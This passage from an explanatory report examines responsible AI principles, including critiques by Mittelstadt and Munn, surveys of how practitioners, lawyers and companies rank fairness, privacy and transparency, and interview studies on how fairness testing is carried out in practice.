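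The encryption result suggests that part of this conflict is the temporary kind, which a hospital can reduce by spending more money. However, encryption hides the updates while the hospitals exchange them, whereas noise makes it harder to extract facts about a patient from the finished model. Whether encryption solves the problem therefore depends on what the hospital means by privacy. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the direction and size of a trade-off depend on the method, the data and the setting, and that these studies cover specific tasks. The studies are good evidence that improving one dimension often worsens another, but unlike the fairness theorems, they do not show that better engineering could never remove the trade-off.

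### Agreeing without a shared theory

People who disagree about what fairness is may still agree on a rule about it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that much of the law works this way. People in a legal dispute settle on an outcome and a fairly modest reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thought this made society more stable and let people with different beliefs show one another respect. A later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), adds that people also agree on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about particular cases. Without such phrases, people with sharply different beliefs could hardly write a constitution.

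A list of AI principles records agreement on abstract phrases, whereas the trade union and the company agree on a practice when they both accept a yearly audit. The engineer and the regulator could likewise agree that the company must publish all four rows of the table every year, even if they never agree on which row defines fairness. The theorems show that no tool can satisfy everyone's definition, but a shared duty to test and disclose is still possible.

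Courts decide case by case what a constitutional principle such as "equality" requires, and their decisions bind even people who prefer a different reading. Most AI principles have no equivalent of a court, so each company can decide for itself what they mean.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes a similar point by comparing AI with medicine, where principles have had a real influence. The paper identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

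- Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history, and scandals have shaped its rules. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study.
- Ethics committees, professional boards and earlier cases help doctors turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient.
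- A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. A software engineer usually needs no licence and so has none to lose.

Mittelstadt also calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people will interpret them differently according to their political and philosophical beliefs. Support for a principle is therefore not support for the rules that people derive from it. Everyone at the company may support fairness, but the engineer still needs a separate argument for equal precision, and the regulator needs one for equal selection rates, because the number of guidelines that mention fairness is not evidence for either rule.

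The contrast with medicine is slightly overstated, since hospitals also face financial pressures and private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt accepts this but replies that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests. Medicine also took a long time to build its institutions, so the lack of similar ones in a young field like AI does not mean that principles have failed there. Mittelstadt accepts that the principled approach would count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The EU's AI Act provides part of such a framework.

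Mittelstadt's remedies include independent audits, case studies of real commercial systems and licences for developers of high-risk AI. The paper also cites research on professional codes in general, which found that a code changes conduct only when an organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it.

### Whether principles are useless

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define a word like "sustainability" to suit itself, and even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. They are isolated because the engineers who are supposed to apply them learn little ethics at university and then join an industry that Munn describes as sexist and racist. They are toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. The outside council that Google announced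 in 2019 to check its projects against its AI principles, for example, had no power to stop a project. Munn also argues that the principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work.

Defenders of guidelines reply that Munn judges all of them by the worst. One detailed set breaks seven principles into more than 70 requirements and gives some guidance on conflicts. It suggests, for example, that accuracy may matter more than explanation in healthcare, but that explanation matters more in policing and the two matter about equally in recruitment. The defenders also see a use for vague principles. No tool can satisfy every measure of fairness, and the best measure varies by case, so they argue that a guideline should state the general value and require developers to choose a measure, test against it and disclose their choice.

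The defenders have the stronger argument here. A single definition of fairness for hiring, sentencing and medicine would be a mistake, so leaving the definition open does not make a principle meaningless. But their solution lets the company choose the definition. The maker of the hiring tool could choose equal precision, pass its own test and truthfully announce the result without mentioning that women get through at 0.4 times the rate of men. Disclosure is much more useful when the company must also publish its results on the measures it did not choose.

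The defenders largely concede that guidelines lack enforcement and say it has to come from elsewhere. They point to the EU's CE mark, which manufacturers can often put on a product themselves to declare that it meets EU requirements. But the law backs that mark, and authorities can take falsely marked products off the market. Munn's objection still applies to voluntary guidelines without such backing.

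Munn proposes instead consulting the groups that AI harms most and doing more practical work on accuracy, documentation, audits and penalties. The defenders answer that many guidelines already call for most of this, especially transparency. That answer is weak because mentioning transparency is easy and few guidelines come with practical tools. Still, auditors need a standard to check against, and a principle can be its first draft.

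The charge that principles waste resources has the least support. Munn gives no figures for what the guidelines cost and no evidence that the same people and money would otherwise have gone into audits or legislation. A company might just as easily have spent the money on its products.

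## What surveys of practitioners, companies and experts show

Few guidelines rank their principles, so researchers survey people to learn which ones they put first. Privacy ranks high in most surveys of practitioners. Fairness and transparency rank near the top in some and near the bottom in others, largely because the surveys use different questions and cover different systems. Most companies surveyed now have a responsible AI policy, but very few have put all the relevant safeguards in place.

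### Practitioners compared with the public

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups in the United States. The first was a sample of 743 people that matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. The second was 755 crowdworkers, who do small online jobs such as labelling data for AI. The third was 175 practitioners, most of whom answered an open call on Twitter. Excluding everyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 people in the three groups.

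Each person first chose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. They then rated some of the values on a five-point scale for a particular system, such as one that a bank uses to reject loan applications. Finally, they said which of two values developers should put first when the two conflict.

Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers gave similar answers, except that fewer chose accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

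The groups agreed more on how to resolve conflicts between values. All three put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. The question about fairness and privacy closely resembled the dispute over asking job applicants for their ethnicity, so most respondents would apparently side with the company's lawyer.

The public and practitioners disagreed most about whether to prioritise fairness or performance. The public was almost evenly split, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and the type of system. Respondents as a whole favoured performance in systems that diagnose patients or recommend films, but fairness in systems that approve loans or show advertisements. Someone who generally ranks one value above the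 other may therefore reverse that order for a particular system.

About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as leaning liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance. The Twitter call may also have attracted practitioners with a particular interest in ethics, so the 140 who answered could care more about fairness than their colleagues do.

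Everyone in the survey saw the same definitions, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk that two people who chose fairness meant different things by it. The survey defined a fair system as one that treats all people equally, and the engineer and the regulator could both accept that definition without changing their verdicts on the hiring tool.

### Practitioners compared with lawyers

A comparison with people who make or apply the law would be more informative about regulation. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed practitioners and "lawmakers" about 21 principles taken from an earlier literature review. They received 99 complete responses from 20 countries, using questionnaires in English and Chinese. Law practitioners were the largest group of respondents, at 29%, so "lawmakers" here seems to mean lawyers more than legislators or regulators.

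Respondents rated how much they agreed that each principle was significant. Transparency came first with 77.8%, followed by accountability with 71.7% and privacy with 69.7%. The two groups ranked the principles similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Khan and colleagues' survey gives no good reason to think that practitioners and lawmakers disagree about fairness. In the survey, 39 of the 52 practitioners (75%) and 21 of the 29 lawmakers (72%) supported it, and one changed answer from a lawmaker would move the lawmakers' result by more than three percentage points. Khan and colleagues do see a difference, because lawmakers ranked fairness fifth and practitioners ranked it seventh. They suggest that practitioners may find the idea hard to interpret in technical terms. But practitioners ranked it lower only because they supported several other principles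 even more strongly.

The overall ranking is also fragile. The comparison between the groups covers only 81 of the 99 respondents, and among them sustainability had 69 supporters, accountability 68 and privacy 66. Few published guidelines mention sustainability, but when people can endorse every principle on a list, an uncommon one can get as much support as the most familiar ones.

Forty-five of the 52 practitioners agreed that the lack of legal frameworks was a challenge for AI ethics, and the same number said so about the lack of bodies to monitor it. The survey ended in April 2022, before the EU had passed its AI Act. These answers suggest that people who build AI don't simply want regulators to leave them alone, though they don't show support for any particular law.

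Respondents to Khan and colleagues' survey put transparency first among the principles, and they also expected people to disagree about what it was. Asked how badly various problems would affect transparency, 77% said that different interpretations of principles would have a major or catastrophic effect.

### Which principles practitioners know

Being aware of a principle is different from supporting it, though survey summaries sometimes treat the two as the same. In *Ethics in the Age of AI*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023) asked 100 practitioners which of Australia's eight principles they were aware of. Privacy received 18% of the answers, reliability and human-centred values 15% each, accountability 13%, and fairness and transparency 12% each.

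The survey's percentages must be shares of all the answers, because they add up to 100 even though people could tick several principles. So the 18% for privacy is not the share of practitioners who had heard of it. The percentages fit a total of 355 answers exactly. If that was the total, 64 of the 100 practitioners ticked privacy, 43 ticked fairness, 42 ticked transparency and another 12 said they knew all eight principles.

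Pant and colleagues also asked how hard the principles were to follow. Human-centred values had the largest share of "very challenging" answers (27%), just ahead of privacy (26%) and transparency (24%). Privacy also had the most answers at the easy end of the scale (12%), perhaps because it is harder to protect for developers who handle medical records than for those who handle weather data. Most of these practitioners (71%) had worked on AI for two years or less.

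The most common reason they gave for knowing about AI ethics was workplace rules and policies, ahead of the news and personal interest. If practitioners learn their principles at work, privacy may rank first because employers have had to comply with data protection law for years. A larger survey, *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025), fits this explanation. It questioned 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, about half of them in North America. Respondents in the EU and the UK were less familiar than North Americans with most principles, but not with data protection, the right to privacy or the EU AI Act.

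Baldwin and colleagues' survey compared jobs as well as regions. Product managers, requirements analysts and researchers said they were familiar with most of the principles. Software testers and specialists in security or privacy said they were less familiar with them, except for data protection and privacy. Women, and people who worked for governments or medium-sized companies, reported more familiarity than others.

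How people dealt with ethical risks also depended on their jobs. Managers wrote guidelines and arranged training, while developers examined a model's outputs and looked for more representative data. Testers looked for faults that affected vulnerable users. Security staff mostly relied on encryption and access controls. At the company with the hiring tool, a manager writing a policy and a developer replacing a dataset could both truthfully say they were working on fairness.

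An average of practitioners' opinions also doesn't show whose opinions are heard. Baldwin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Olson and colleagues, which found that software developers from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often than other developers. A quarter of the developers from marginalised groups did not feel able to intervene when an ethical problem arose. The people most likely to notice that a hiring tool is unfair may therefore have little influence over whether the company releases it.

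### What forced choice reveals

If an engineer and a lawyer each rate fairness and privacy five out of five, a survey records perfect agreement. But if each can keep only one principle, the engineer might keep fairness and the lawyer privacy. The ratings miss this disagreement because respondents can give every principle the top score.

Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, used a forced choice for this reason. In July 2025 they emailed 8,000 software developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 responses, of which they kept 860. They asked about the AI tools that developers use in their work, such as coding assistants. For each kind of work, the developers chose the five most important of eight principles. Six came from Microsoft's responsible AI framework. The researchers added steerability (the user can redirect the tool) and goal maintenance (the tool keeps to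 the user's aims as they change).

| Principle | Share of developers who chose it |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 85% |
| Privacy and security | 77% |
| Transparency | 72% |
| Goal maintenance | 68% |
| Accountability | 67% |
| Steerability | 67% |
| Fairness | 32% |
| Inclusiveness | 32% |

If everyone had picked five of the eight principles at random, each would have scored 62.5%. Fairness and inclusiveness received about half of that. One developer asked, "Surely all of them are important but at which stage?", and said that current tools did not yet do the basics well. Choudhuri and colleagues likewise warn against concluding from the results that any of the eight is optional.

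Developers' answers varied with the kind of work. In the researchers' model, a typical developer had about a 17% chance of choosing fairness for development work such as coding, but about a 39% chance for work such as documentation, mentoring and talking to clients. Reliability mattered slightly less for design and planning, where some developers were willing to accept mistakes in return for new ideas. A few comments mentioned conflicts between principles. One developer worried that a check for bias might expose personal attributes that the AI should not have access to.

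These results differ from those of Jakesch and colleagues, whose practitioners were unusually keen on fairness, perhaps because the two teams asked about different things. Jakesch and colleagues asked about AI systems in general, in a survey that went on to discuss loans and medical treatment, where an unfair system can seriously harm strangers. A developer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug has less reason to think about discrimination, so the same person could easily choose fairness in one survey and leave it out in the other.

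Jakesch and colleagues asked the same people to pick five principles and to rate principles on a five-point scale. Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did, but after the researchers adjusted for demographics, practitioners rated it slightly lower. They also gave lower ratings to privacy, safety, accountability and transparency. Ratings partly reflect how freely a person gives high marks, while a forced choice gives everyone the same number of picks and so measures only which principles they put ahead of others.

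Forced choice also has drawbacks. If respondents can pick only five values, a developer who considers fairness essential but ranks it sixth gives the same answer as one who does not care about it. The scores depend on the length of the list too. If respondents picked five of 12 values at random, each value would score 42%, and a shorter list would raise that figure. The 76% of the US public who chose safety from 12 values is therefore a stronger result than the 77% of developers who chose privacy from eight.

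The table compares three principles across the surveys that give figures for practitioners.

| Survey | What the figures count | Privacy | Fairness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 52 practitioners | Agreed that the principle was significant | 83% | 75% | 100% |
| Khan and colleagues, 29 lawmakers | Agreed that the principle was significant | 79% | 72% | 86% |
| Pant and colleagues, 100 practitioners | Said they were aware of the principle (calculated from shares of answers) | 64% | 43% | 42% |
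| Choudhuri and colleagues, 860 developers | Chose it among five of eight | 77% | 32% | 72% |

Privacy is ahead of fairness in every row, but only narrowly where respondents could agree with every principle. The figures for transparency range from 42% to 100%. These figures are compatible, because a practitioner may not think of transparency as an ethical principle unprompted but still support it when a questionnaire lists it. The evidence better supports the conclusion that practitioners rank the principles differently depending on what the AI system is for. It is not enough to establish a general order.

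### What large companies report

Surveys of organisations usually cover what a company has done, not what its staff believe. Researchers from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture surveyed 1,000 companies in February and March 2024 for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). All respondents were top executives who knew about their company's decisions on responsible AI, and all the companies had annual revenue of about $500 million or more.

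Each company received two scores out of 100. The organisational score measured how it governed AI, such as through training, support from leaders and a process for identifying risks. The operational score was based on the executive's report of which AI risks were relevant to the company and which safeguards against them were fully in operation. About 9% of companies reached the top level for organisation, but only 0.8% reached it for operation, and none reached it for both. The average operational score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored zero.

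Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies are better at planning responsible AI than at carrying it out. They are probably right, but their scoring makes the gap look larger than it is because it gave companies partial credit for unfinished governance processes but none for unfinished safeguards. A company halfway through everything would have scored 50 for organisation and zero for operation.

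The executives were mostly positive about responsible AI. About 49% saw it as a way to increase revenue and 43% as a way to improve the company's reputation, while only 13% said it slowed innovation. More than half of the companies had a team from several disciplines working on it, and 45.5% had an ethics board or something similar. But 88% believed that the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, should deal with the risks of generative AI. A company that buys a hiring tool built on such a model can therefore support accountability but expect the model's developer to take responsibility for the risks.

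The paper has conflicting evidence about regulation. Companies exposed to more regulation had lower scores on both measures, but healthcare companies did well, which Reuel and colleagues attribute partly to strict regulation. The negative correlation does not show that regulation makes companies less responsible, because heavily regulated companies may face more risks, and companies that named more risks had lower operational scores.

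Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and again in 2025. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where level two means a company is still integrating its practices and level three means all the necessary ones are in place. So a typical company had a policy but had not finished putting it into effect, which is close to what Reuel and colleagues found.

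Respondents most often named a lack of knowledge and training as an obstacle (59%, up from 51% the year before), followed by budget or resource limits (48%), uncertainty about regulation (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Only 14% blamed a lack of support from executives, though the respondents were themselves in senior positions. Lack of ethical knowledge was also the most common challenge in the survey by Khan and colleagues, cited by 82% of respondents. This is one of the more convincing results because the two surveys reached different kinds of people three years apart.

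Respondents also said which rules and standards had influenced their decisions about responsible AI.

| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | not asked | 36% |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency | not asked | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
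| OECD AI principles | 21% | 16% |
| None | 17% | 12% |

When companies say what shapes their decisions, they are much more likely to name a law or a detailed standard than a list of principles. The GDPR influenced about four times as many companies as the OECD's list did, and two detailed frameworks for managing AI each influenced at least twice as many as the list. The principles may still affect companies indirectly, through the laws and standards that borrowed from them.

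### Which risks companies act on

Both company surveys asked which AI risks were relevant, and Stanford HAI also asked which ones the organisation was actively reducing.

| Risk | Reuel and colleagues, relevant (2024) | Stanford HAI, relevant (2025) | Stanford HAI, actively reducing (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51% | 54% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity | 47% | 72% | 61% |
| Unreliable or inaccurate output | 45% | 74% | 71% |
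| Environmental impact | 30% | 14% | 6% |
| Unfairness | 29% | 30% | 22% |

The two surveys differ on most figures, but in both, about three in ten companies considered unfairness a relevant risk. By comparison, fairness appears in roughly four in five published guidelines. In Stanford HAI's survey, the share of organisations working to reduce unfairness fell from 29% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, while the share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%.

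A charitable explanation is that many companies use AI for jobs such as forecasting demand or summarising documents, where discrimination seldom comes up. Another explanation is that inaccurate output and security breaches hurt the company, while an unfair rejection mostly hurts the person rejected. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, because neither recorded both how a given company used AI and why it ignored a risk. Either way, a company's published support for fairness is weak evidence that it is working on fairness.

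### Who answered and who paid

Executives have a reason to rate their own company's ethics generously, even in an anonymous survey. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this bias and tried to reduce it, for example by testing the questions in advance and asking some of them indirectly. They surveyed only companies that had already identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years. This excluded large companies that had given the subject no thought, so the true average is probably lower than the one they report.

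If 11% of organisations have no responsible AI policy, about 89% have one, far more than the 37% of companies that Just Capital found had disclosed any principles. The samples differ, and some companies keep their policies private. Nobody outside a company can check a private policy or tell whether it is a detailed procedure or a single page.

The 11% also comes from a question about what responsible AI policies had achieved. Respondents could pick from seven benefits, including more customer trust and better business results, and only one drawback, a slower launch. That list makes the survey likely to find more benefits than drawbacks. Still, some of the business leaders' answers were unflattering. Among the 8% of organisations that reported AI incidents, the share that called their own response excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

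Accenture and McKinsey sell advice on AI, so they benefit from the finding that most companies have started on responsible AI but few have finished, though that does not make it wrong. Reuel and colleagues published their questions and scoring rules, so readers can see that partial progress counted toward only one of the scores. Sponsorship probably affects the choice of questions and respondents more than the accuracy of the results. Consultancies mostly work for large companies, so the surveys cover large companies and their executives' concerns, but not rejected applicants or trade unions.

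The surveys of individuals have a similar bias. Most of the researchers who surveyed Microsoft's developers worked there, and six of the eight principles on their list were Microsoft's. Only about 15% of the developers they emailed replied, perhaps the ones with the strongest views on AI. All of this research is also geographically limited. Only nine of the 161 studies of practitioners that Deng and colleagues reviewed had participants from Asia, and Stanford HAI's survey has no responses from China. These results are not a reliable basis for describing what practitioners or companies there think.

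### Experts on international alignment

In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) convened an international panel of academics and practitioners. The magazine's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* reports the panellists' views on the claim that codes of conduct and standards were sufficiently aligned across countries for global companies to implement responsible AI effectively.

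Of the panel, 63.9% disagreed with the claim and 8.3% strongly disagreed, a total of 72%. Another 16.7% were neutral, 2.8% agreed and 8.3% strongly agreed. These percentages fit a panel of 36 people, with 26 against the claim, six neutral and four in favour. The organisers chose the panellists, so the vote is not a precise measure of what experts in general think, and the panellists' reasons are more useful than the percentages.

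Several panellists thought the principles themselves were already aligned. Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M saw the same themes, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, in international initiatives, technical standards and laws. Katia Walsh of Harvard Business School agreed that companies broadly share the principles but said putting the specifics into practice was very different.

Part of the difficulty is that key terms have no shared definition. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that standards bodies have no common language and that "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" lack agreed definitions. He worried that organisations would pick whichever standards they liked. Definitions of "artificial intelligence" also differ between countries. Ben Dias of the company IAG said that the United States and the EU define it broadly, as machine-based systems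 that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, while the British definition depends on whether a system is adaptive and autonomous. A simple scoring program could count as AI under one definition and not the other, and a company would then have to follow AI rules for it in only some countries.

Other panellists pointed to countries' different political priorities. Jeff Easley of the Responsible AI Institute said that some countries focus on privacy while others put innovation or national security first. Douglas Hamilton of the stock exchange company Nasdaq complained that the EU writes rules that reach beyond its borders, which makes it harder for countries to harmonise their policies. Nanjira Sambuli of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who took neither side, saw alignment at first glance but fierce geopolitical competition over how to interpret the codes.

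The minority replied that there is enough alignment for companies to work with. David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovations thought the fundamentals were sufficiently aligned. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity listed some of them, including risk management, human oversight and disclosure. Amit Shah of the AI company Instalily.ai said that "waiting for 'perfect' alignment is a cop-out", because global companies deal with complicated regulations all the time.

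The two sides are closer than the vote suggests. Nobody in the minority claimed that the rules were the same everywhere, and many of the panellists who saw fragmentation still wanted companies to act. They differed mainly over how much alignment is sufficient, and the claim did not define "sufficient". MIT Sloan Management Review advises companies to invest in compliance, adopt an internal standard and fall back on the common principles where the law has gaps. This advice is sensible, although BCG could presumably earn fees by helping companies follow it.

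Teddy Bekele of the farming cooperative Land O'Lakes, who disagreed with the claim, suggested that companies follow the strictest standards. That works when countries' requirements differ only in degree, such as keeping records for five years in one place and ten in another, but not when they conflict. If one country required the hiring tool to be equally precise for men and women and another required equal selection rates, the company could not satisfy both by being stricter. It would need a different tool in each country, or human recruiters with different instructions.

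### Whether responsible AI covers jobs

Experts and companies are further apart on employment. In 2026 the magazine and BCG asked their panel whether responsible AI practices should address AI's effects on the workforce as well as the risks of the systems themselves. Nearly 80% agreed or strongly agreed, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*.

Bruno Bioni, who founded Data Privacy Brasil and sat on the panel, strongly agreed. He argued that governance becomes a narrow technical exercise if it ignores what AI does to workers. He also wanted the debate to cover not only job losses but also how AI splits up tasks, monitors workers and gives employers more power over them. On digital labour platforms, for example, software already sets pay, allocates shifts and ranks workers. Bioni proposed that unions negotiate safeguards, such as limits on surveillance and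 a right to be consulted before an employer introduces AI.

In the 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, only 16% of organisations considered job displacement a relevant risk, down from 20% a year earlier, and 11% were acting to reduce it. The panel discussed what companies should do, while the survey covered what they were doing. Executives may agree with the panel that somebody should protect workers but leave it to governments, which would also fit how little company guidelines cover unemployment.

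## What interviews and experiments show about principles at work

People who build AI know more about responsible AI principles than they did in 2019, and more of them have tools, procedures and job titles for applying the principles. But researchers keep finding that companies give this work low priority and that their guidance is too general to use. Whether a team tests its product for unfairness depends on its deadlines, training, industry and country, and on whether its managers expect regulation. Experiments are rare. In one, showing developers a code of ethics made no detectable difference to their decisions. In another, information about regulation changed managers' plans.

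### What has improved

Deng and colleagues give the fullest account. Of the 161 studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined these methods. The number of studies grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024, so earlier findings can be compared with later ones. Several things seem to have improved from about 2023.

Practitioners seem to have become more aware of responsible AI. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it. Privacy was the main exception, because of data protection law. In later studies, even people with no formal responsibility for responsible AI could explain why it mattered. The best evidence comes from Vaast (2025), who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who described a general shift towards taking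 AI ethics seriously. Most other comparisons involve different people. For example, Oldfield and colleagues (2024) found that more of their respondents considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, but the two teams recruited their respondents differently.

Fairness testing has also become more routine. In the earlier studies, developers found biases "by happenstance" or after a public complaint, and some companies told staff to avoid "public calamities" instead of looking for bias. Smith and colleagues (2025) describe fairness specialists with established testing procedures. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools. At the company with the hiring tool, routine testing would mean comparing men's and women's results before every release instead of only after a newspaper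 reports a problem.

Companies have created jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of free fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, but in later studies practitioners were adapting these toolkits to their own products. Madaio and colleagues (2024) also saw data scientists and product managers change the items on a fairness checklist to suit their work.

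More companies also ask users to help test their systems, though usually after settling the main features. Consulting users would still leave out some of the people most affected. The users of a hiring tool are recruiters, so a company could consult all of them without hearing from a rejected applicant.

Some of this improvement may come from who took part. Later studies could recruit people with responsible AI job titles because those jobs now existed, and they are more likely than the average developer to work with well-run procedures. The rise in awareness is probably real, since Vaast found that awareness rose in the same people, but the typical company may have changed less than the later interviews suggest.

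Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which developed one of the toolkits whose growing use they report, and all nine have written studies that met their criteria for inclusion. Their main criticisms apply to large technology companies, though, so there is no obvious sign that they favored their employer. They also give inconsistent figures for the United States, saying in one place that about 80% of the studies included American participants and in another that 38% recruited there. Either way, the findings describe American practitioners better than Asian ones, who seldom took part. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where conditions may be different.

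### What has not improved

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 report that the available guidance and tools are too abstract for real projects. These figures count papers that mention a problem, so they don't measure how many companies have it, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some. Still, the same complaints appear in every period from 2019 to 2025, including the years when awareness was rising.

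A typical example of abstract guidance is a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) cites it as too imprecise for a developer to measure or enforce. It is also hard to take literally, since a lender has good reason to look at an applicant's income and credit record, so the developer has to guess what the writer meant.

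Bughin (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, mostly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Similarly, many tools check a finished model's outputs but offer little help with earlier decisions, such as what problem to solve, which data to use and how to label it. If a company trains its hiring tool on the ratings of a manager who favoured men, testing the outputs can reveal unequal results, but the company should have questioned the ratings before training.

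Responsible AI guidance also fails to reach many employees. Most large organisations say they have a responsible AI policy, but in a 2024 survey by the software company Workday, four in five employees said their company had yet to share guidelines on responsible AI use. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, cite that result alongside their own survey of practitioners. Most of their respondents considered diversity and inclusion essential for reducing bias, but few organisations consistently put them into practice.

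Some researchers have responded by designing tools with the people who will use them. Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which prompts developers to think about possible harms while building a prototype. Only 19 of the 161 papers propose a tool for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Most of the others that discuss the problem only call for more tailored tools.

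### Time, staff and money

Practitioners most often blame a lack of time and people. Some told Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. Responsible AI teams usually have to work within a schedule and budget set by the product team, and managers tend to resist checks that would cost money or delay a launch. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, whose projects covered 23 countries, and found that they often put fairness behind accuracy, deadlines and missing features.

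A survey of software developers shows the same pressure. According to *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents whose top priority was meeting deadlines said their priority interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Both groups reported significantly more interference than developers who put quality first. The groups are small and the developers were judging their own work, but the pattern fits what people say in interviews.

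Responsible AI jobs can also be insecure. Deng and colleagues cite three studies on this point, including Rakova and colleagues (2021) and Ali and colleagues (2023). Rakova and colleagues found that an organisation's culture, structure and resources are important influences on whether responsible AI work succeeds. Ali and colleagues' subtitle refers to "the individualization of risk among ethics entrepreneurs", meaning that employees who push for ethics inside a company personally bear the risk. Practitioners in several other studies described burnout, and some said that colleagues avoided the field because other teams had more resources.

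Most of the 24 practitioners interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review said their companies had acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as a threat to their reputation or a compliance risk. This was partly because the companies had no measures of success. A product manager can easily show what a two-week delay costs, but nobody can identify a discrimination complaint that a test prevented.

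For this reason, practitioners often tell executives that responsible AI will protect the company's reputation and save money in the long run. This argument can work, but an employee who relies on it can't defend a fairness test that turns out to be unprofitable. Hadley and colleagues (2024) found companies that followed ethical practices only when these suited their business, and Metcalf and colleagues (2019) described firms that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

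### Knowledge of the measures

More time would not be enough, because many practitioners do not understand the measures they are supposed to use. In four studies between 2021 and 2025, including one by Cinca and colleagues (2025), people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often could not tell important measures apart. These included disparate impact, which regulators use to compare overall selection rates, and equal opportunity, which engineers use to compare selection rates among qualified applicants. A developer who confuses the two could approve the tool without realising that there was anything to dispute.

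Misunderstandings also lead to mistakes that look like progress. In a study of toolkits, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that some participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. A model can still infer sex from other details, such as an applicant's hobbies or career breaks, and deleting the column makes the results harder to check. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found practitioners who ran every measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists trusting charts they did not fully understand and inventing reasons for a model's suspicious behaviour.

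Some of the 26 practitioners in the study by Boufaied and colleagues at first confused fairness with accuracy. In other studies, specialists in design and policy said that generative AI had added to the confusion about fairness. Testers can compare a hiring tool's scores across groups of applicants, but it is much less clear what would make a chatbot's answers fair or which groups to compare.

If a practitioner cannot distinguish two measures of fairness, a survey in which they rank fairness first is weak evidence of what they would accept as a fair system. Many disagreements about what principles mean may therefore stay hidden until someone has to choose a measure.

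### Unclear responsibility and differences between jobs

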